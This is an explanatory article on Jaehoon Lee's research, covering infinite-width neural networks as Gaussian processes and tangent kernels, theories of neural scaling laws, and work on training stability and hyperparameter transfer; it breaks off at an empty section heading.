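# Jaehoon Lee's research on neural scaling laws and test-time compute

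## Who is Jaehoon Lee, and what did he help show about very wide neural networks?

Jaehoon Lee is a machine-learning researcher who trained as a theoretical physicist. He studies neural networks, the layered models behind modern AI, particularly how their behaviour changes as they grow. Much of his early work at Google dealt with idealised networks whose layers contain infinitely many units, because their mathematics is simple enough to solve exactly. He later co-wrote a theory of why a model's error falls at a predictable rate as the model or its dataset grows, and a study of when extra computation while answering can replace a larger model.

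According to Jaehoon Lee's Google Research staff profile, he received his physics doctorate from MIT in 2015 and was a postdoctoral fellow in the String Theory Group at the University of British Columbia until 2017. He entered machine learning that year through the residency programme at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. In 2019 he co-organised a workshop on theoretical physics for deep learning at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. According to his website, he spent seven years at Google, mostly with Brain and then at Google DeepMind working on the science of pretraining, before joining Anthropic in June 2024. The bibliography site dblp lists him as *Jaehoon Lee 0001* to distinguish him from researchers of the same name at Yonsei, Utah, Kyushu and Samsung. Its latest entry for him is the 2025 conference version of the study on test-time compute. He has made no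 known public forecasts of AI progress or statements on AI risk.

### Basic terms

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts these weights and constants, called the network's **parameters**, usually by gradient descent. The computer repeatedly measures the error on some examples and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The learning rate controls the size of these changes.

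**Test loss** is a model's average error on data it did not train on. **Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training a language model, on a broad body of text. A **FLOP** is one arithmetic operation, the unit researchers use to count computation. Under a **power law**, loss is proportional to scale raised to a fixed negative power, and the **scaling exponent** is the size of that power. Ten times the scale cuts the loss by about a fifth if the exponent is 0.1 and by nine tenths if it is 1. A **kernel** is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. One can use these scores to predict the answer for a new input, roughly by blending the known answers for training examples that resemble it.

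### A random network with very wide layers

Before training starts, a network's parameters are random numbers. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, worked out what kind of function such a network computes when its layers are very wide. Take a unit that sits above a layer of $N$ units. Before its nonlinearity, its value for an input $x$ is

$$z(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j\,\phi_j(x),$$

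where $b$ is a random constant, $\phi_j(x)$ is the output of unit $j$ below, and $W_j$ is a random weight with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. The terms of the sum are independent, share one distribution, and shrink as $N$ grows. That is the setting of the central limit theorem, so the sum approaches a bell curve (a Gaussian) even if a single term looks nothing like one. The same holds for several inputs at once: $z(x)$, $z(x')$ and so on are jointly Gaussian. Mathematicians call a random function with this property a Gaussian process. Its average here is zero, so its covariance $K(x,x')$, which measures how strongly the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ vary together, describes it completely. This covariance is a kernel.

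Radford Neal had shown this in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer, and had suggested that deeper networks might behave similarly. Lee and colleagues extended the argument to any depth. Once one layer is Gaussian, the next layer again adds up many independent random terms, and the reasoning repeats. The kernel starts as $K^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,(x\cdot x')/d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the random constants. Each further layer updates it:

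$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinearity, and $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from $K^{l-1}$. A deep network with infinitely many parameters thus reduces to one function of those three numbers, applied once per layer.

Prediction then takes no training at all. In Bayesian terms, one starts with every function the random network might compute, weights each by how well it agrees with the training examples, and averages. For a Gaussian process the average has an exact formula:

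$$\bar{z}(x^*) = K(x^*,X)\,\big[K(X,X)+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I\big]^{-1}\,t,$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs, $t$ for their correct answers, $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ for an assumed noise level and $I$ for the identity matrix. A companion formula gives the variance, so every prediction comes with an error bar. The price is a matrix with one row and one column per training example. Its size grows with the square of the dataset, and the time to solve the system with the cube.

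The Gaussian process did well on small image problems. Lee and colleagues compared it with trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer below, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it reached 55.7% accuracy, against 53.1% for the best trained network with the same nonlinearity. It was more accurate in eleven of twelve comparisons, and trained networks came closer to it as they got wider. The team reported seeing no clear advantage in its experiments from networks' ability to learn their own features, which people commonly credit for the networks' success. This is limited evidence, though, because fully connected networks are a poor choice for photographs and 55% is a low score on CIFAR-10.

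At the same time, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) gave a stronger proof of the same limit in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*. Their proof lets all the layers widen together, which is closer to how engineers build bigger networks, whereas Lee's main argument takes the layers to infinite width one after another.

### Gradient descent on a wide network

The result so far concerns Bayesian averaging, and practitioners train networks by gradient descent instead. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernel that governs this case. For a network with output $f$ and parameters $\theta_p$ it is

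$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

The kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much a training step on example $x'$ changes the network's output at $x$. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting parameters and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width it is the same for every random start and stays constant throughout training.

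What does this imply for the parameters themselves? Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that one can replace a sufficiently wide network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f^{\text{lin}}_t(x) = f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_0).$$

This is like approximating a curve by its tangent near a point. The model is linear in its parameters but still a complicated function of the input. The approximation works because a wide network has so many parameters that each needs to change only slightly to produce the required change in output, and curvature hardly matters over such small changes.

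For squared error, the linear model's whole course of training has a closed-form solution. At time $t$, with learning rate $\eta$ and correct answers $Y$, the outputs on the training set are

$$f^{\text{lin}}_t(X) = \big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)\,Y + e^{-\eta\Theta t} f_0(X).$$

The network's predictions on the training data start out random and approach the correct answers exponentially, fastest along the eigenvectors of $\Theta$ with large eigenvalues. After long training, the prediction averaged over random initializations is $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$. This has the same form as the Gaussian-process prediction, with a different kernel and no noise term.

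The team also proved that, below a critical learning rate, the gap between a network of width $n$ and its linear version stays within a bound proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ throughout training, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. In one experiment, the spread of outputs from 100 networks, each with three layers of 8,192 units, closely followed the formula. A wide residual network, a convolutional design used in practical computer vision, also tracked its linear version on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. But the gap grew with the size of the dataset, and under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the network and its linear version could drift apart late in training.

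In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues gave a separate, fully rigorous proof that a wide enough trained network makes approximately the same predictions as kernel regression. They also computed the tangent kernel exactly for convolutional networks and found that it did not perform much worse than convolutional networks of finite width.

### Kernels against real networks

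"Not much worse" could hide a good deal, and Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran the systematic comparison. They took three architectures: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (which slides the same small filters across the whole image) that flattens its final layer into one long vector, and a convolutional network that averages its final layer over all image positions, a step called pooling. For each they trained a plain finite network with a small learning rate and squared error, as close to the theory's assumptions as possible, and computed both infinite-width kernels. A single kernel for the pooled architecture took around 1,200 GPU hours. These are their test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

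| Architecture | One finite network | Average of 64 finite networks | Tangent kernel | Gaussian-process kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.3 | 84.1 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

The kernels score ten points higher than a single fully connected network because the network carries noise from its random starting parameters. Averaging 64 networks (second column) removes most of that noise and gives almost exactly the kernel's score. A single pooled convolutional network, however, beats both kernels, and averaging widens its lead to about six points.

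Lee and colleagues then added standard training tricks one at a time. Some of these break the match with the theory, notably large learning rates and weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. The gains were most striking in the convolutional network without pooling. With the weights scaled as in the theory, its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 75.9% when the team combined weight decay with early stopping. Adding a large learning rate raised it to 77.5%, about ten points above the network's kernels.

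These numbers bear on the main objection to the research programme, that a fixed kernel cannot learn features. Features are intermediate quantities that hidden units compute from the raw input, such as the presence of an edge or a wheel. In the infinite-width limit, the hidden units barely change during training, so which images the network treats as similar is settled before it is trained on any labels. Aitchison (2019) made this point about Bayesian networks in *Why bigger is not always better*, arguing that the infinite network "cannot do any form of representation learning" because its kernel depends only on design choices. Matthews and colleagues had already warned that Gaussian-process behaviour may be undesirable for a similar reason, and Chizat, Oyallon and Bach had argued that infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent are in a "lazy" regime that may be too simple to describe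 realistic networks.

The objection is correct about this limit, and Lee and colleagues noted in 2019 that hidden activations move by a vanishing amount. It is less clear how much the missing features matter for performance. Their absence did not visibly hurt a fully connected network on CIFAR-10. They probably account for much of the convolutional networks' advantage, since that advantage is largest under the training tricks that push a network out of the kernel regime. One mechanism is known. A convolutional network reuses its filters at every position, which ought to help it recognise shifted objects, but at infinite width and without pooling this reuse provably has no effect on the output. In the 2020 experiments, a narrow network with weight decay handled shifted images much better than a wide one.

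However, a tuned preprocessing step called regularised ZCA whitening, which reduces correlations between pixels, raised the pooled kernels' accuracy to about 83% and narrowed the gap to one or two points. The kernels' deficit on this benchmark was therefore partly due to tuning. But accuracy on one small dataset probably understates the disadvantage of a fixed kernel. Pretraining helps because features learned from a broad body of data transfer to new tasks, and a kernel fixed in advance has no learned features to transfer. The objection applies to this particular infinite-width limit, and other researchers scale the weights differently as width grows to obtain limits in which the kernel changes.

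### Tools and applications

Progress was slow at first because researchers had to derive the kernel for each architecture by hand. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019), including Lee, released a software library in *Neural Tangents* that derives the kernels automatically from a description of the network. Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020), in *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*, fixed a mismatch between theory and practice. The usual theoretical scaling erased the effect of relative layer widths, while the scaling that engineers use made the tangent kernel diverge. Their version avoids both problems. Nguyen, Novak and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks*, used kernels to compress data. They adjusted the pixels of ten synthetic images, one per CIFAR-10 class, until kernel regression on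 those ten alone classified real test images with about 65% accuracy, against a previous best of 40%. The same approach also produced training sets for ordinary networks, which reached about 50% from ten images. Abstracts listed by Google Research describe two more uses that Lee worked on, better-calibrated uncertainty estimates and a low-compute signal for ranking candidate architectures. In the abstract of a talk titled *Exploring Infinite-Width Limit of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee named neural scaling laws as another application.

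The largest of these projects has the clearest link to scaling laws. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the computation over many machines and reached five million training images, with a kernel matrix that filled about 100 terabytes of disk. In a separate run, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 gave 91.2% accuracy, then the best for a pure kernel method. They also found that test loss fell as a power law as they added data, across four to five orders of magnitude. The exponent was larger for more elaborate kernels and for test images from a distribution closer to the training data. None of these kernels learns features, so power-law improvement with more data does not require feature learning, though feature learning may change the exponent.

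## Why does a model's error fall as a power law, and what sets the rate?

The kernels that Adlam and colleagues ran on millions of images improved as a power law, as ordinary neural networks do. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) proposed a theory of why this power law arises and what determines its exponent. Lee is one of five authors, with Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer, Jared Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma. Their names are in alphabetical order, which doesn't reflect who did what. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2024) published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

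The theory turns on whether the resource that grows, data or parameters, is the one holding the model back. Suppose a small model trains on an ever larger dataset. After a while it cannot make use of more detail, and extra examples only average out the accident of which examples it happened to see. Bahri and colleagues call this **variance-limited** scaling. If the model is enormous, data is the bottleneck, and each new example lets the model represent finer detail. That is **resolution-limited** scaling. Both kinds also occur when the model grows, which gives four cases:

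| What grows | What stays fixed | Kind of scaling | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A small model | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width of the model | A small dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Data | A very large model | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data |
| Parameters | A very large dataset | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data |

In the variance-limited cases, the loss levels off at a floor set by the fixed resource, and the power law describes only the gap between the loss and that floor.

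### Where the exponent of 1 comes from

Take the small model with growing data. Let $\theta_\infty$ be the parameters that training would reach with unlimited data. A sample of $D$ examples gives a slightly wrong picture of the whole, with random errors whose variance is proportional to $1/D$, so training ends at $\theta_\infty+\delta$ for some small random shift $\delta$. If the loss is smooth, one can expand it around the limit:

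$$L(\theta_\infty+\delta) = L(\theta_\infty) + L'\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{T} L''\,\delta + \dots$$

When the loss is averaged over all possible draws of the dataset, the shifts in the linear term mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of at most order $1/D$. The squared term cannot cancel, and it is proportional to the variance of $\delta$, which also scales as $1/D$. The average loss is therefore $L(\infty) + c/D$ plus smaller terms. The architecture and the dataset affect the constant $c$ but not the exponent.

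The argument for width is almost the same. The predictions of a network of width $w$ scatter around those of the infinite-width limit with variance proportional to $1/w$, so the excess loss also falls as $1/w$. (A deep network's parameter count grows as the square of its width, so the exponent for parameter count is 1/2.) The argument requires only that the limit exists and that the loss is smooth around it. The team did not rigorously prove the data result for training on small random batches, which is how practitioners train.

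### Filling in the data manifold

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but most combinations of values look like static. The resolution-limited theory assumes that real data lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions, the **data manifold**, whose dimension $d$ is called the **intrinsic dimension**. Sharma and Kaplan had already proposed that $d$ sets the exponent for model size in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). In the acknowledgements, they thank Lee for discussions and Bahri for stressing that the idea might also work for dataset size.

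Imagine cutting the manifold into cubes of side $s$. It takes about $s^{-d}$ of them to cover it. With $D$ examples, roughly one per cube, the typical distance from a new input to its nearest training example is therefore

$$s \sim D^{-1/d}.$$

On a two-dimensional surface, four times as many examples halve this distance. In 40 dimensions it takes $2^{40}$ times as many, about a trillion.

Bahri and colleagues used this to prove an upper bound on the test loss. They assume that the model fits its training examples exactly, and that the model, the true function and the loss each have a limited rate of change. The loss at a distance $s$ from a training example is then at most a constant times $s$, so the test loss with $D$ training examples is at most a constant times $D^{-1/d}$. A companion theorem gives $P^{-1/d}$ for a model with $P$ parameters, if the model can match the true function at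 $P$ points.

The theorems guarantee an exponent of at least $1/d$, and the team expected typical exponents to be several times larger. Squared error is flat at its minimum, so a small mistake in the prediction costs only the square of that mistake. And networks built from ReLU units, a common nonlinearity, compute piecewise linear functions. A straight line that approximates a smooth curve over a distance $s$ is off by about $s^2$, and squaring gives a loss of about $s^4$:

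$$L \propto D^{-4/d}.$$

Sharma and Kaplan derived the same exponent, $4/d$, for parameters by treating each parameter as adding one more linear piece. Constant pieces would give only $2/d$. Unlike $1/d$, the $4/d$ exponent is a conjecture about typical cases, and error can fall faster if the target is unusually simple.

### The same result from a kernel

For linear models, which include the infinitely wide networks of the previous section, the team could calculate the loss directly. A kernel has a list of eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ in decreasing order, each measuring how strongly the kernel responds to one pattern of variation across the inputs. Suppose they fall as $\lambda_i = i^{-(1+a)}$. Training on $D$ examples pins down roughly the first $D$ patterns, and the loss comes from what is left over:

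$$L(D) \propto \sum_{i>D} i^{-(1+a)} \propto D^{-a}.$$

This shortcut works when $a$ is large. For smaller $a$, the team got the same exponent with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered systems. The calculation assumes the target depends equally on all the features, which fits synthetic tasks better than real labels.

The exponent also depends on the dimension through the kernel's smoothness. A kernel with $t$ continuous derivatives on a $d$-dimensional manifold has eigenvalues that fall at least as fast as $i^{-(1+t/d)}$. If it is no smoother than that, $a = t/d$, and the exponent is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

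The linear model also has a symmetry between data and parameters. One can shrink the model by keeping a random subset of its features, or shrink the training set by keeping a random subset of its examples. Swapping the two operations turns the formula for the loss in one case into the formula for the other. Bahri and colleagues call this a duality, and it implies that the exponents for data and parameters are equal.

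### What an exponent costs

Call the part of the loss above the floor the reducible loss. Scaling up by a factor $k$ multiplies it by $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent, so halving it takes

$$k = 2^{1/\alpha}.$$

Halving the error requires 2 times the scale at an exponent of 1, 4 times at 0.5, and 1,024 times at 0.1. Under the $4/d$ rule, an exponent of 0.1 corresponds to a 40-dimensional manifold.

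Small errors in the exponent therefore matter a great deal. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn that fits can understate exponents by more than a factor of two if they leave out the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes. If the true exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes a 32-fold increase in scale instead of a 1,024-fold one.

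### How the predictions fared

In the cleanest tests, a random "teacher" network labels synthetic inputs and "student" networks learn to imitate it, so the experimenter can choose the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan varied the number of inputs from 2 to 19, estimated $d$ from distances between neighbouring activations in the students' last hidden layer, and found $4/\alpha \approx d$. They also tested two more predictions, which would probably fail if this match were a coincidence. When they changed the loss from the square of the error to its $p$-th power, the exponent changed to about $2p/d$, as the theory requires. When the target was the sum of a three-input function and a separate six-input function, the exponent depended only on the six-input function. Bahri and colleagues then confirmed the exponent $4/d$ for dataset size, with inputs of 2 to 9 dimensions.

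The rule fits real data less consistently. In Sharma and Kaplan's tests, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 matched it well, but their power laws on three other image datasets were less distinct. Bahri and colleagues, using two architectures on standard image datasets, describe the relationship between exponent and dimension as "less clear". The rule did worst on language. Earlier measurements put the model-size exponent for language models at about 0.076, which implies about 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan measured 90 or more in a small GPT-2 model, and their method tends to underestimate high dimensions. This satisfies the inequality $\alpha \gtrsim 4/d$ but is, in their words, "quite far from equality". Activations from one continuous passage of text had a dimension of only about 7, so a single number may not describe this manifold. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment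 and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, describes another difficulty. The manifold account implies that a model should improve steadily on every example, but Kaplun and colleagues found that this does not happen.

Bahri and colleagues tested what the data exponent depends on. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones changed the loss but not the exponent, while adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed the exponent strongly. This is what one would expect if the network mostly learns the structure of the inputs and needs little extra data to learn the labels. The results support the idea that the inputs set the rate, but they do not show that dimension is the property that matters.

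The measured variance-limited exponents were close to 1 across several datasets, architectures and losses, but the experiments were very small. The models in the data experiments had about 1,000 parameters, and many were only 8 units wide. The width experiments used about 100 training examples. Both used full-batch gradient descent with small learning rates, close to the conditions the theory assumes. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on similar image datasets with Adam, a popular optimiser, and got exponents near 0.5. They could not reproduce the value of 1 and suggest that different learning rates and initialisations may be the reason. In the model that Bordelon and colleagues (2024) present in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, networks approach infinite-width behaviour at a rate of 1/width early in training, but later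 the exponent depends on the architecture and task. The "universal" exponent therefore seems most reliable for gently trained networks near the theory's idealised limit.

### Are these separate regimes?

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, object that variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling are "*not* different scaling regimes". Any training setup has a bottleneck resource and a plentiful one. The loss follows the data-dependent exponent as the bottleneck resource increases and the exponent of 1 as the plentiful one increases, so both laws hold at once for the same model. In their usage, the details of the data and model determine the regime, which fixes the value of the data-dependent exponent.

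This disagreement is mostly about terminology, since the table above already pairs the cases that way. Their more substantial correction comes from calculations showing that, in models with random features, the noise from having finitely many features can slow improvement from extra data even when parameters far outnumber examples. A model that seems large enough can therefore still be partly limited by its size. They also show that uneven weights can give finite-width corrections an exponent other than 1.

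The omission that *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* identifies is probably more serious for AI forecasting. Developers usually increase data and parameters together to get the most from a computing budget, but each of the four cases holds one of them fixed or treats it as unlimited. Variance-limited scaling has limited relevance while both keep growing, though it could matter more if developers run short of data.

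### Rival explanations for language models

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from text instead of geometry. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They propose that more data lets a model use tokens from further back.

Correlations between tokens weaken with distance, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$ for tokens $n$ places apart. In a corpus of $D$ tokens, sampling noise is about $D^{-1/2}$ and hides any correlation weaker than that. Setting the two equal gives the furthest useful distance:

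$$n^* \sim D^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Seeing further back also makes the next token less uncertain, and the remaining reducible uncertainty falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. Substituting $n^*$ gives a reducible loss of

$$L \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The formula has no free parameter to adjust to the learning curve, only two measured properties of the text:

| Corpus | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted data exponent |
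|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (AI-written children's stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch and compared their learning curves with the prediction. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent matched the predicted one, within the confidence intervals, when the fit used up to ten of the curve's first twelve points. On WikiText, it matched even when the fit used all eight points. By the halving formula, halving the error takes about 42 times as much data on TinyStories and 136 times as much on WikiText.

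This result is better for language than any the manifold account has produced, but the test was small. The useful distance ranged only from a few tokens to a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. The correlations in WikiText follow two power laws, and the team used the one for short distances. They also had to estimate $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models, because counting long word sequences is infeasible. Several unrelated architectures gave consistent values, which makes it more plausible that $\gamma$ is a property of the text.

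Cagnetta and colleagues say that theories with fixed kernels "offer limited guidance" for language models, which learn their features. They expect kernel methods to scale much worse because these methods cannot quickly learn to use all the tokens within reach. This weakens the kernel derivation as an account of language models, and Bahri and colleagues had themselves found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones. The objection does not apply to the manifold argument, which does not assume a fixed kernel, but that argument still leaves the GPT-2 mismatch unexplained.

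Barkeshli and colleagues show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't contain one. Many other theories trace the power law in the loss to one in the data, usually in word frequencies, where a few words are very common and most are rare. If a model must learn many separate facts or skills whose frequencies follow such a pattern, it learns the common ones first and the loss falls smoothly. Barkeshli's team trained two-layer transformers, the architecture behind language models, to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still followed one, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and a power law fitted the curves much better than an exponential did. Simply counting transitions would give an exponent of 1 for data, which they identify with variance-limited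 scaling.

They then made the training text gradually more like real language, starting from sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The parameter exponent dropped from about 0.98 to about 0.5, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. So structure in the data affects the rate, even if the power law can arise without it. Barkeshli and colleagues add that the manifold explanation "appears to be inapplicable" here, since discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. But the explanation may still apply, because Sharma and Kaplan look for the manifold in a network's internal activations, which are continuous even when the input is discrete.

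Predicting the right exponent does not establish a mechanism, either. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, builds on the observation that networks store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping vectors. The average squared overlap is 1/width, and in their model so is the loss. They fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 to openly available language models, close to the exponent of 1 that Bahri and colleagues derive for width for an entirely different reason. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match does not identify what drives the loss throughout the network. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026), Enoch and Dohmatob use only word frequencies and a narrow representation to get scaling curves that closely match experiments on two text collections. The evidence for a theory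 is stronger when it correctly predicts how the exponent will change with the data. The manifold theory has done this for synthetic tasks, and Cagnetta and colleagues have begun to do it for text.

### Progress "modulo scale"

Bahri and colleagues end by noting that known exponents let researchers estimate what they will gain from more data, larger models or more computation, although with small exponents a constant-factor improvement requires orders of magnitude more scale. They suggest that one might therefore require "truly non-trivial progress" in machine learning to happen "modulo scale", meaning that it goes beyond extrapolating the existing curve. A method that shifted or steepened the curve would meet this standard. They add that the right combination of algorithms, models and data might also produce emergent behaviour at new scales, and cite GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from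 a few examples in its prompt.

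## How well do small training runs predict large ones?

Measuring progress "modulo scale" requires knowing what scale alone would bring. A developer trains a series of small models and extrapolates their trends to a run that is too expensive to repeat, to predict whether it will train stably, what loss it will reach, and which tasks the finished model will be able to do. Small runs are quite informative about stability. They predict loss well over short extrapolations in scale, but they predict task scores much less consistently.

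### Will the large run train stably?

Large runs sometimes fail where smaller runs with the same settings succeed. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Lee, looked for ways to study such failures with less compute. They examined two known problems.

One arises in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. The model computes a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for the tokens and scores each pair:

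$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the vectors. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, then turns these scores (called logits) into weights. If the logits grow very large, almost all the weight falls on a single token and training breaks down. Dehghani and colleagues had run into this with a 22-billion-parameter vision model.

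The other problem affects the model's final outputs $y_i$, which a softmax turns into probabilities $p_i = e^{y_i}/Z$, with $Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$. Adding the same constant to every $y_i$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop the outputs from all drifting by the same amount. Late in training they can become extremely negative.

Wortsman and colleagues found that both problems also occur in small models if the learning rate is high enough. The outputs drifted even in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. The remedies developers had used on large models also worked on small ones. Normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them, known as qk-layernorm, stops the attention logits from growing too large. A small penalty on $(\log Z)^2$, known as z-loss, stops the outputs from drifting.

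To compare models, the team defined learning-rate sensitivity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\min(\ell(\eta),\,\ell_0)-\ell^*\big].$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the best loss at any rate tested, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training, which caps the penalty for a run that diverges. The average covers seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Qk-layernorm lowered the sensitivity considerably, but sensitivity still rose with model size, and it rose faster when the team added layers than when they widened them.

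They also predicted a training failure. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 had diverged. A curve fitted to the smaller models implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01 without qk-layernorm. When they trained this model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

The same approach revealed a problem that few people had documented. Adam-type optimisers divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus a tiny constant, epsilon, which prevents division by zero. Gradients shrink as models grow, and at the largest scale and learning rate tested they were about as small as the default epsilon of $10^{-8}$, so the updates were too small. Lowering epsilon to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model. These results cover slow divergence but not the sudden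 spikes in loss that also affect large runs.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that larger models were easier to tune, which seems to contradict the finding that sensitivity rises with size. They drew training settings at random and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Wortsman's measure averages over very high learning rates and penalises runs that fail there, while Lourie's counts how many settings are nearly optimal. Both findings can be true, because a large model could have more good settings and still fail worse at extreme ones.

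### Do the best settings carry over?

A poor learning rate wastes computation even when training is stable, and the largest models are too expensive to train a dozen times to find a good one. Developers therefore use a parameterization, a rule for how the initial weights, fixed multipliers and learning rates should change with a model's width. The best known is the maximal update parameterization, or muP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu designed so that networks keep learning features at infinite width. Its supporters had presented it as the only rule that lets a learning rate tuned on a narrow model work on a wide one.

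Everett, Xiao and nine colleagues, including Lee, tested that claim in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024). They trained tens of thousands of transformers, combining four parameterizations with three optimisers at fourteen model sizes, from 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters.

Everett and colleagues' theory depends on how closely a unit's weights line up with its inputs, which they call alignment. A unit adds up $n$ products of weights and inputs. The sum grows as $\sqrt{n}$ if the weights and inputs are unrelated, because the products largely cancel, but as $n$ if training has lined them up, in which case wider models need lower learning rates to compensate. Earlier theorists assumed that weight updates line up fully with their inputs. Everett and colleagues measured intermediate alignment that kept changing during training, so they tried learning-rate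 rules based on both full alignment and no alignment.

Once each type of layer had its own learning rate, all four parameterizations could transfer settings. With Adam, the best base learning rate changed little with width in three of them. The exponent was −0.05 for the standard parameterization, −0.02 for the one used in tangent-kernel theory, and −0.06 for muP. An exponent of −0.06 means the best rate falls by about a quarter when width grows 128-fold, the full range of the study. The fourth, mean-field, did worse, with an exponent of 0.26. The team traced this mostly to the epsilon problem and proposed a version of Adam without epsilon.

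The standard parameterization also beat muP. With Adam and tuned per-layer learning rates, a standard model with 15.3 billion parameters reached a lower loss than a muP model with 26.8 billion. Everett and colleagues argue that an earlier comparison favoured muP because it used a separate learning rate for each layer with muP but a single rate for all layers with the standard version.

The main experiments trained every model for 50,000 steps, so the large models saw no more data than the small ones. In practice, developers increase both model size and data, and extra experiments suggested that learning rates should then fall faster with width. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) similarly says that muP does not directly cover longer training on more data. It argues for carrying over an effective learning rate, which also depends on weight decay, from small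 runs to large ones.

Batch size, the number of examples the computer processes before each parameter update, does not follow a simple rule either. Lee was joint first author of the main early study, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018), for which the team trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of model, dataset and algorithm. Doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates needed to reach a given error, then reduced it by less, and eventually made no difference. The batch size at which the reductions stopped varied greatly, and popular shortcuts, such as raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, did not work in general. Adding processors to enlarge the batch therefore shortens training only up to a limit, which developers have to find for each kind of model.

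### What loss will it reach?

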